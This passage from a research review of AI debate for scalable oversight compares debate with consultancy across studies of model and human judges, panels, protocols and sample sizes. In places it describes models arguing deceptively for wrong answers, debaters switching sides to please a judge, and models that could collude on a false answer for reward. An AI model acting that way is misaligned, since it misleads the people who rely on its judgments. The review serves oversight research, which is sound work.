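Debaters are also overconfident. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 three-round debates on policy questions among ten models. After each speech, both debaters privately bet on their chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two probabilities should add up to about 100%, and the researchers could detect overconfidence without judging who should have won. The average bet rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of debates, both debaters' final bets were 75% or higher. Even when models debated copies of themselves and were told they had exactly a 50% chance of winning, the average bet rose from 50% to 57.1%.

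The study cost $13, and an outsider could easily repeat it with current models. Its questions had no correct answers, so it can't show whether debaters are less confident when defending a falsehood than when defending the truth. Until someone shows that they are, a judge shouldn't treat a debater's professed confidence as evidence. *The Confident Liar* (2026) gives another reason for caution, especially about critics. It used token probabilities to detect serious reasoning failures in two-agent debates, and this worked much better for the agent that built an answer (AUROC 0.80) than for the one that audited it (0.63).

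### Panels of judges

An obvious remedy for one unreliable judge is to use several and take a majority vote. This works well if their errors are independent, but Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that they are not. The study gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For k judges with average error correlation φ, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

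k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The number of effective votes can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however many judges of this kind a researcher adds. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right roughly 94% of the time. On a second dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the truth, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But a test on pairs of responses also gave about two effective votes.

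Panels aren't always a waste. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, 21 judge configurations amounted to about 2.6 effective votes but still outperformed every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a judge from a new family added more than another version of the same one. Laddha and colleagues found almost no benefit: votes among three of their best small judges added 0.06 percentage points. For an outsider with a fixed budget, testing several judges and keeping the best seems wiser than paying for all of them on every debate. (Panels of people raise different issues, since their errors may correlate less.)

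### Checks to run before a debate

Testing a judge mainly requires a labelled set of answers that resemble what the debaters will produce. Including obviously bad answers makes a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful responses to the test, the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores jumped from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at the hard cases. With 800 answers, a researcher can use 400 to adjust the judge and hold out 400 to test it. If the judge is 80% accurate, the standard error of the accuracy measured on the held-out half is two percentage points.

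The judge should see each item in both orders. When two debaters defend rival answers, the researcher swaps the answers along with their arguments and can average the two probabilities. In a proposer-critic debate, the solution has to come before the objection, so the researcher can swap only the order in which the prompt lists the possible verdicts. The researcher then adds filler to the argument for the right answer, and separately to the argument for the wrong one, and counts how many verdicts change. The same test would make sense for known tricks from trained debaters, such as capital letters and passages that impersonate the judge.

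The researcher uses the first 400 answers to recalibrate the judge. If the judge's "90%" answers are right 70% of the time, the researcher replaces 90% with 70%, does the same for other values, and then checks the Brier score and ECE on the held-out answers. A correction fitted to answers shown without critiques may fail once a critic is added, so the researcher should then run a small pilot of debates with known answers. Elasky and colleagues suggest also checking at this stage whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong. If it isn't, their results suggest that debate will not help.

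Each of the 800 items has four versions (the original, one swapped and two padded). Ten votes on each version make 32,000 verdicts, which would cost about $40 at the price estimated earlier for a Qwen3-8B judge on Tinker.

The researcher should also keep the judge's raw outputs. Yang and colleagues ran debates in which accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. They couldn't tell how much of the rise was due to debate, because their program recorded "A" whenever it failed to read a first-round verdict, and they hadn't logged how often this happened.

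Researchers need to repeat all of these checks when the judge model changes, and they may have to change it if a hosted service retires the model. A newer version isn't necessarily better at judging. Yang and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy from one MiniMax release to the next on any of the three datasets they used for this comparison. The prompt needs retesting too, since the instructions that helped Hsiao's newer judges made the older ones less accurate.

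## Debates between unmodified models

A researcher with a tested judge can run debates without training any models. The researcher varies the protocol, meaning who argues for what, in what order, for how long, and what the judge sees. Since 2024, several groups have done this, mostly to find out whether debate helps a weak judge. It helps fairly reliably when the judge lacks facts that the debaters can quote. Results are mixed when the judge can see the whole problem but isn't skilled enough to solve it, which is closer to the situation debate was meant for.

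### From hidden stories to visible problems

Khan and colleagues got an early, strong result by having two copies of GPT-4 Turbo argue about a story of roughly 7,000 tokens that the judge hadn't read. Each debate lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. Model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after a consultancy and 48% with no help. Human judges scored 88%, 78% and 60%. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

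A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered about 60% of the accuracy lost when the judge couldn't read it. Most of that gain probably came from the quotations. When the researchers removed the tool that verified quotes, accuracy fell, because debaters could defend wrong answers with invented evidence. When they removed the arguments and left only the quotes, accuracy rose above its level in ordinary debates, because the arguments had given the wrong side a chance to mislead the judges.

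Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested whether the result extended to other gaps between judge and debater. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. In three tasks, an article was hidden from the judge, and debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. In five other text tasks, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, nothing was hidden. Debate beat consultancy on these too, but only GPT-3.5 did better with debate than when answering alone (p = 0.037). Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and the debaters had no knowledge that Gemini 1.5 Pro lacked, since they were copies of it.

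Results with newer models are still mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate 100 pairs of claims about little-known developments in science and technology. They asked each judge for its opinion before and after the debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068). Both judges were right about most pairs before the debate, so their accuracy had much more room to fall than to rise.

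### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues looked for a rule that predicts when debate helps a judge who can see everything. In their protocol, the critic may agree with the proposer's solution. Both then make speeches, and a weaker judge labels the solution right or wrong. The baseline, open consultancy, uses the same proposer and solution but no critic.

The researchers used 976 competitive-programming problems from CodeContests+, where a correct program has to pass hidden tests. They also used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from example grids and must produce the exact output grid. They tried five pairings of debater and judge. Some pairings had a large gap in ability. On the puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 63% alone, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 13%. Other gaps were modest. On code, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B solved 68%, and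 its judge, gpt-oss-20B, solved 59%.

Debate raised macro-F1, the average of the judge's scores on right and wrong solutions, above consultancy in three of the five pairings. The gain was 14.0 points for Qwen3.5-122B with a Qwen3.5-35B judge on code, 14.0 for the Gemini pair on puzzles, and 15.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 with an Opus 4.5 judge on puzzles. With a simpler judge prompt, the Qwen3.5-122B gain fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the safer estimate. On code, the score changed by +1.4 points for the gpt-oss pairing and −0.2 for Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3-4B. Neither change was significant, though the experiment could have missed gains of up to about three to five points.

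The critic corrected different faults in different judges. The Qwen3.5-35B judge tended to accept wrong solutions. After reading the critic's opening statement, it accepted them 35 percentage points less often and accepted correct ones about as often as before. Opus 4.5 tended to reject correct solutions. With the critic, it accepted them 33 points more often, but it also accepted wrong ones 8.5 points more often.

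The extra computing that a second debater uses does not seem to explain the gains, at least on code. Adding a second consultant, which solved the problem independently and defended its own answer, did not significantly change macro-F1 for the larger Qwen pair and lowered it by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

### Two conditions for a gain

Elasky and colleagues give two conditions to explain why only three of the five pairings gained. First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. They measured this by comparing the critic's decisions to agree or disagree with a solution against the verdicts of a judge who saw only the solution. In the two pairings that didn't gain, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the critic in the smaller Qwen pair was 0.7 points better. The debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them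 in all five pairings, so that advantage, though a more obvious predictor, can't explain the difference.

Second, the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The researchers reviewed transcripts and recorded whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. In the three successful pairings, it had done so in 91% to 100% of the full debates where its verdict was correct. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smaller Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% in consultancies to 53% in debates.

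Even the successful judges may not have checked the critic very hard. When they could see the critic's view, their macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's own. *When does debate help a weak judge*, the blog post on the same project, reports that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must be due to difficulty, since critics make mistakes on harder problems, but the team concedes that "the judge's behavior is likely just rubber stamping". The high rates of checking don't rule this out, because they cover only the cases in which the judge's verdict was correct.

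A judge that copies a good critic works well for labeling answers today, but the critic's opinion alone would work nearly as well. The judge is useful only if it can resist a critic that tries to mislead it, and these experiments didn't include such a critic. A commenter on the post objected that the protocol was not really adversarial and looked more like a grader with some scaffolding, which seems fair.

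The two-condition rule also rests on only five pairings. In the two that showed no gain, neither condition was met, so the data can't show whether failing just one would block a gain. The critic and judge always came from the same developer, and usually from the same model family, so they may share blind spots. Elasky and colleagues call the rule a hypothesis.

Another experiment gives some support to the first condition. The team kept the larger Qwen pair's coding debates but replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic. The debate score barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837, while the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.805. Debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, as expected if the advantage came from the critic being more skilled than the judge. When the team also used the simpler prompt, the advantage was 1.9 points and no longer significant.

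The original prompt instructed the judge to distrust the proposer's defence of its own work and to make its own independent check. Removing both instructions raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's consultancy score by eight points and hardly affected its debate score. A researcher who uses a judge prompt that works poorly for consultancy could therefore produce a sizeable gain for debate by accident. No prompt was best for every model, though. The simpler one lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because the judge began returning verdicts that the researchers' program couldn't read.

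### Adding mathematics

In June 2026, the team added three mathematics pairings to the blog post. The table shows the judge's macro-F1 in all eight pairings, broken down by what the judge saw.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
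| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

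The team counts five of the eight pairings as gains over consultancy, including the first two in mathematics. These gains are less impressive when debate is compared with showing the judge only the solution. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 with the solution alone, 0.682 after the proposer had defended it, and 0.746 after a full debate. The critic offset the harm from the proposer's defence but did not improve on the solution alone. Only four of the eight pairings scored more than about one point higher with a full debate than with the solution alone, and the smaller Qwen pair scored five points lower on mathematics. Any study that compares debate only with consultancy risks missing this.

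Mathematics problems with a single final answer also have a weakness as a test, because a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Elasky and colleagues give this as their reason for leaving such problems out of the paper. In one pilot debate, the critic approved a correct answer without checking the step the whole argument depended on, yet a critic like this counts as right when graded against the answer key.

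Faulty answer keys can do more damage. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, debate raised the judge's false positive rate to 90%, from 30% when the judge saw only the solution. The team blamed errors in the benchmark. One task described a range of dates that included both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give ten days, but the tests accepted only nine. Both debaters read the task the natural way and the judge agreed, but the tests marked them wrong. An automated review found at least one flaw in 57% of the tasks. Reading a few dozen of the judge's apparent mistakes by hand takes little effort and can help catch such errors.

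### Choosing a side

Kenton and colleagues examined what changes when a debater picks its own side by selecting debates from their existing data in which one debater happened to defend the answer it would have given anyway. In open consultancy, judges usually accepted the model's answer even when it was wrong. Adding an opponent made judges much better at spotting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. Because the model chose correctly 84% of the time on the text tasks without hidden information, the losses on right answers were enough to cancel the gains. Overall accuracy was about the same as in open consultancy for the strongest judge and lower for the weaker ones. Debate might still be worthwhile in training, where rewarding a wrong answer is worse than failing to reward a right one.

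When debaters are assigned stances, a model must be able to argue well for something false, and this has proved surprisingly hard. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, debaters assigned the wrong answer often conceded. The researchers reduced this problem by picking the most plausible wrong answer for each question.

A coding project at New York University never got past the models' trouble arguing for their assigned answers. The researchers wanted people who couldn't program to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, with one model arguing for each. They ran two pilots with five judges, first using GPT-4 Turbo on easy functions and then Claude 3 Opus on harder ones. One function counted the sentences that begin with "I". A model acting as a consultant had to argue, wrongly, that the function would return 1 for the text "Hello world", and it claimed that the text met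 the condition in an abstract sense. Another debater called its own answer implausible. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the prompt hinted at deception, and on the harder problems, the models defending correct answers also made mistakes.

The researchers dropped the project in that form, but they did not count it as evidence against debate. Their consultants had failed to fool people who knew nothing about programming, so there was no deception for a debate to expose. This suggests that any study with assigned stances could benefit from first piloting consultancies for the wrong answer. If the judge is rarely fooled, the experiment needs harder questions or consultants who are better at deceiving.

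Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, separated what a model believes from what is true by using 145 moral and contentious questions with no agreed answer. To establish a model's belief, they asked each question five times, reworded it, and discarded any question on which a model's view changed. Four models then debated one another before a Claude 3.5 Haiku judge, arguing both sides of each question. All four were more persuasive when they defended their own view. Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without seeing the debates, it rated those that went against a model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

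Even when a model chooses its side, it may not argue for what it believes. When the researchers described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the debaters, the models often switched to the side they expected the judge to prefer. They rarely switched without a description of the judge. A study that lets models choose their sides should therefore tell them as little as possible about the judge.

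The finding about belief makes results from debates with assigned stances harder to interpret. Models usually believe the correct answer, so a debater defending a falsehood is often arguing against its own belief. Some of the advantage of defending the correct answer may come from earlier training that made the models honest and gave them little practice at lying. None of these studies trained its debaters to win, and such training could remove that advantage.

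### Turns, rounds and questions

In a sequential debate, the second speaker replies to an argument the first has just made, and the first can't answer the last reply. In a simultaneous debate, both write each round without seeing what the other is writing. The 2025 study by Carro and colleagues found a clear bias towards the second speaker in five of six sequential match-ups, while Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between the two formats. The type of question may explain the disagreement, because a judge with no facts to rely on, as in a moral dilemma, probably gives more weight to whoever spoke last.

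Simultaneous turns are safer and cost nothing extra, but order can still affect the result because the judge has to read one speech before the other. Researchers who assign stances can randomise the order instead of judging every debate both ways. Kenton and colleagues found this sufficient, and it halves the cost of judging.

More rounds have not helped. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds and found that model judges were most accurate after one or two. The accuracy of GPT-3.5, a weak judge, fell significantly after the second round. Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one and saw no significant effect. In Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches 94% to 99% of the time. These results are disappointing because debate is supposed to work by narrowing a dispute step by step.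 Kenton and colleagues suggest that extra rounds may become useful once debaters are trained to use them. For a study of unmodified models, one critique is a sensible default.

Letting the judge ask questions has not helped either. In the hidden-story experiments, questions made no difference to human judges' accuracy and slightly lowered model judges' accuracy. Elasky and colleagues tried them in preliminary runs, found no significant effect and left them out. Kenton and colleagues also left them out, citing the earlier result. This is surprising, since a judge can ask about the point it finds most confusing, but weak judges may not know what to ask.

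### Letting the debaters change their minds

A more radical change is to drop the contest. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told two disagreeing models to find the truth together. In each turn, both models identify the crux, the point on which their disagreement depends, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weak judge reads the exchange.

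The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level questions that exactly one of the two models had initially answered correctly. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, averaged 62.1% accuracy with the collaborative protocol, 57.0% when the models argued separately without seeing each other's work, and 49.2% when the models had to defend their first answers in a debate. The lower score for debate than for separate arguments suggests that the exchange itself confused these judges. When the researchers varied the judge for one pair of models, collaboration helped the weakest judges most, but stronger judges did about three points better with debate.

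The judge contributes very little in the collaborative version. The models agreed on at least 96% of questions, and in the reported counts for GPT-4o-mini, the judge accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. Accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the right model persuaded the wrong one. In each pair, one model was clearly better on these questions, and always accepting its first answer would have scored 64.6% on average, slightly more than the protocol did. Users wouldn't always know which model to trust, but the discussion would add little for those who did.

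Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest, and acknowledge that both protocols are vulnerable if the models are not. Their own protocol looks more vulnerable than debate when used for training. If a judge approves nearly everything the models agree on, both models can earn a reward by agreeing on something false, whereas in a zero-sum debate at least one side has a reason to object.

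### What forty questions can detect

Outsiders can repeat the simpler experiments cheaply. Fleming's *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* reran the hidden-story experiment using the original researchers' public code. Fleming used GPT-4 Turbo for every role and took its first argument each time, without selecting for persuasiveness. Running six conditions of 40 questions each took about four hours and cost around $60.

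The judge got 16 of the 40 questions right without help and 33 after a debate. That is a rise of 42.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 10, far too large to be chance. After consultancies, it was right in 39 of 40 cases when the consultant defended the correct answer and 13 of 40 when the consultant defended the wrong one, which averages 65%. (Fleming gives the average as 57.5%, but the counts don't support that figure.)

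Debate with questions from the judge scored 30 out of 40. Its score differed from that of debate without them by three correct answers, or 7.5 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is about 9 percentage points, so the result is compatible with judge questions helping, hurting or doing nothing. It therefore gives little support to Fleming's suggestion that such questions may help only when the debaters are more persuasive.

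A short calculation shows what a study of a given size can detect. If two protocols are each about 80% accurate and each runs on n separate questions, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n)

An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two protocols, at the usual 5% significance level, if the difference is about 2.8 times its standard error. With 40 questions per protocol, that is 25 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,000 questions per protocol.

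Running both protocols on the same questions makes differences between them easier to detect, because a question that is hard under one is usually hard under the other. Elasky and colleagues did this, and in their two null pairings, about 980 coding problems were enough to detect differences in macro-F1 of 3.3 and 4.6 points. With 40 problems, those limits would grow by a factor of √(976/40), or about 5, to roughly 16 and 23 points, making even the largest gain they found, 15.7 points, easy to miss.

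Forty questions are therefore enough to confirm that debate helps a judge who can't see the text, but most of the open issues require more. At Fleming's cost per question, testing all six conditions on 1,000 questions would cost about $1,500. Most researchers could spend less by testing fewer conditions. Since extra rounds and questions from the judge have shown so little effect, researchers would get more from their budget by testing three conditions (the solution alone, the solution with the proposer's defence, and the solution with one critique) on as many questions as they can afford.

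## Studies with human judges

The 2018 proposal allowed the judge to be a person, and testing debate with human judges requires no more model access than testing it with model judges. A researcher samples the debates once, for a few dollars, and shows the transcripts to participants recruited online. The researcher must also pay the participants and get approval from an ethics board, but doesn't have to train a model. Other researchers can reuse the saved transcripts with new participants, even after the vendor has retired the model that generated them.

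### Short debates about stories

The first results were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to choose between two answers and could search the story during that time. In one condition, judges also saw the quotations, and in another they saw both the quotations and the arguments.

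For about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried readers and people who had read the whole story. On these, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations and 71.7% with the quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions, so the quotations helped but adding the arguments did not. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of workers said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them.

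The two arguments in each pair did not respond to each other, which might have been the problem, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them five minutes per judgment. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also read both rounds of argument, a difference that was not significant.

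These judges could also abstain, and the scoring rule made more difference than the debate did. At first, the rule rewarded judges for answering if they were at least 60% sure. When the researchers raised this threshold to 75%, wrong answers among judges who read both rounds fell from 20.7% to 13.3%, but right answers also fell, from 72.2% to 64.7%.

Both studies tested whether arguments help people who can look things up. A judge who can find the decisive passage doesn't much need a debater, so the results provide little evidence about whether arguments help judges who can't check the source.

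### Hiding the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took the story away from the judge. Their 19 participants, who took turns debating and judging, included 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. Debaters could read the story and reveal up to 250 characters of it per turn. After each round, the judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer, and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

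S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability on the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would score −1.

The team ran 413 sessions, some with people as debaters and consultants and some with GPT-4. The judges were always people.

| Debaters or consultant | Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
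|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human debaters, judges were ten points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04). Debate was also the only condition in which the average judge did better than always answering 50%. With GPT-4, there was no significant difference between the two, probably because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. The coding pilots at the same university later had a similar problem.

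The p-value was calculated as if the sessions were independent, but the same few people judged many of them, and some sessions with different judges shared a story or even a question. The conditions also ran at different times, because the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 and developed the consultancy baseline only in June. On its own, the result would be fairly weak evidence. However, Khan and colleagues later found the same ten-point advantage with human judges and model debaters, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

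Michael and colleagues, who succeeded where the earlier studies failed, had hidden the story from judges, hired skilled debaters, let judges ask questions, and compared debate with consultancy instead of with no arguments at all. Hiding the story seems the most important change, because a judge who can't read it starts near 50% accuracy and can gain a lot from any honest quotation. Longer debates probably don't explain the difference, since the human debates averaged only 2.7 rounds.

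### Judges who already have an opinion

Few of these judges had any view on the answer beforehand. Real supervisors often will, which was one of the 2018 paper's concerns.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 121 claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They selected 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics as judges from a survey of 650 people. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. GPT-4o acted as debater or consultant for three rounds and could cite both reliable and unreliable web sources. Judges could ask questions but couldn't read the sources. Debate and consultancy each had 448 sessions.

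| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The improvements that Rahman and colleagues report, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are the gaps between final accuracy after debate and final accuracy after consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The gaps differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. The 4.7-point gap was not significant (p = 0.2), and neither was a test of whether debate's advantage depended on prior belief (p = 0.13).

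Consultants misled people easily. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges who started with the right one ended with it only 49.3% of the time.

The judges' confidence followed the same pattern. Their Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the judges started slightly worse than that and were only slightly better after a debate.

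The main weakness is that the researchers did not assign judges to protocols at random. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate results therefore come from more practised and probably more careful judges. Initial accuracy was only about two points higher in the debate sessions, so these judges didn't know much more about the claims, but they may have been better at learning from an argument.

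### One debate per person

Carro and colleagues ran their study with human judges as well as the model judges covered in the previous section. Each participant joined only one session, so nobody carried over habits from earlier debates. The questions covered ten developments in science and technology, such as exascale computing and lab-grown embryo models.

Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research and gave up. They rated their confidence, read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. About half of the participants started with the false general belief. Where the split was uneven, the researchers removed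 some responses at random.

The study reports 507 participants in five arms, but the arm sizes add up to 493, and the source of the difference is unclear. The sizes of the last two arms are inferred from the reported percentages. The p-values in the table are corrected for multiple tests.

| Arm | Participants | Accuracy before | Accuracy after debate or consultancy | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
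| Debate, then the same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 (against chance) |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

Only the second arm shows a significant gain. Because its judges started well below 50% accuracy, guessing again would have moved them up towards 50%, but it would also have made right and wrong judges switch at similar rates. Instead, 19 of the 54 judges who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer switched away from it. After consultancy, the rates were nearly equal, with 16 of 39 wrong judges and 18 of 41 right ones switching. Debate seems to have given judges real information, while consultancy seems only to have unsettled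 them, even though it raised their average confidence from 57% to 73%.

The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker. Final accuracy differed by 8.9 points with a standard error of 7.6, which is not significant. The changes in accuracy differed by 18.8 points with a standard error of about 9, which would be barely significant without correction for multiple tests. The two arms also differed in other ways. Consultancy participants questioned the model while debate participants only read, and average pay was £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate.

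Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, but their data don't establish this. Accuracy on the related question was 58.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 67%, so it may have been no better than chance. They note that final accuracy was almost the same in the first two debate arms, but the interval for that difference runs from −15 to +13 points, so a large loss of accuracy is also possible.

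Accuracy still depended on prior beliefs after the debate. In the main debate arm, it rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people with the false general belief and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those with the true one. Neither increase was statistically significant on its own.

### Panels of people

Model judges share many of their errors, which limits the value of a panel. People might share fewer. If three judges are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right with probability

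p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.6, this is 0.648, so three such judges triple the cost for a gain of about five points.

Carro and colleagues tested voting by taking 216 participants from the debate and discussion arms and sorting them afterwards into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. Majority votes were right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes in proportion to confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains were significant (p = 0.028), and Carro and colleagues highlight weighted voting as the most accurate protocol, but its lead over majority voting was two groups out of 72. Most of the gain also came from reading the debate, since the same 216 people improved by about 13 points individually.

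Groups of two to four people were no more accurate after talking for three to ten minutes (62.2%) than before (63.0%), though their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Discussion with two models, one arguing for each side, raised accuracy by about three points, which was not significant. Collecting separate votes is cheaper than arranging a discussion and seems to work at least as well.

Confidence may be more useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. In a pooled sample of debate participants, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with at least 85% confidence. Only about 28% of verdicts met that threshold, so a supervisor would need another way to settle the rest.

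### Whether models can stand in for people

Model judges cost far less than people, so it would help if they responded to debates in the same way. Results from Rahman and colleagues are somewhat encouraging. They gave GPT-4o judges the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the judge's profile and 77.3% when they did not. People scored 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a profile scored 69.8%. Every kind of judge was more accurate after debate than after consultancy.

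Despite similar accuracy, GPT-4o without a profile agreed with the human judge in only 67.9% of debates. Two judges with those accuracies and unrelated errors would agree about 58% of the time, so the model reproduced people's particular mistakes only to a limited degree. Adding the profiles did not raise agreement in debates.

Carro and colleagues got less encouraging results. They told model judges to hold either the true or the false general belief, which brought initial accuracy down to about the human level. Debate then significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. Among judges told to hold the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Someone who used only GPT-5.2 as a judge would conclude that debate entrenches false beliefs, although the people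 in the study tended to move towards the truth.

The order of the arguments also affected small open-weight judges. Without any assigned belief, Gemma-3-4B was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the right answer came first and 27.3% when it came second.

The two studies differ in ways that may explain the conflict. The COVID-19 debaters could cite sources that the judge couldn't read, so the debates contained information that was new even to a knowledgeable model. In the later study, the models probably had most of the facts already and were acting as if they didn't. They were also instructed to answer from their assigned belief but revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, and different models may have balanced those two instructions differently. Model judges are good enough for finding confusing questions and weak debates in a pilot, but they can't yet replace people in a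 study that draws conclusions about people.

### A study an outsider could run

The most useful next study would compare debate directly with consultancy, using random assignment and enough people. It could start with about 100 questions that have known answers and plausible wrong alternatives. Experts should check the answers, a step missing from the study by Carro and colleagues. For each question, a model would write one debate and two consultancies, one arguing for each answer, all about the same length. Having judges read saved transcripts in both conditions would remove the difference between reading and chatting.

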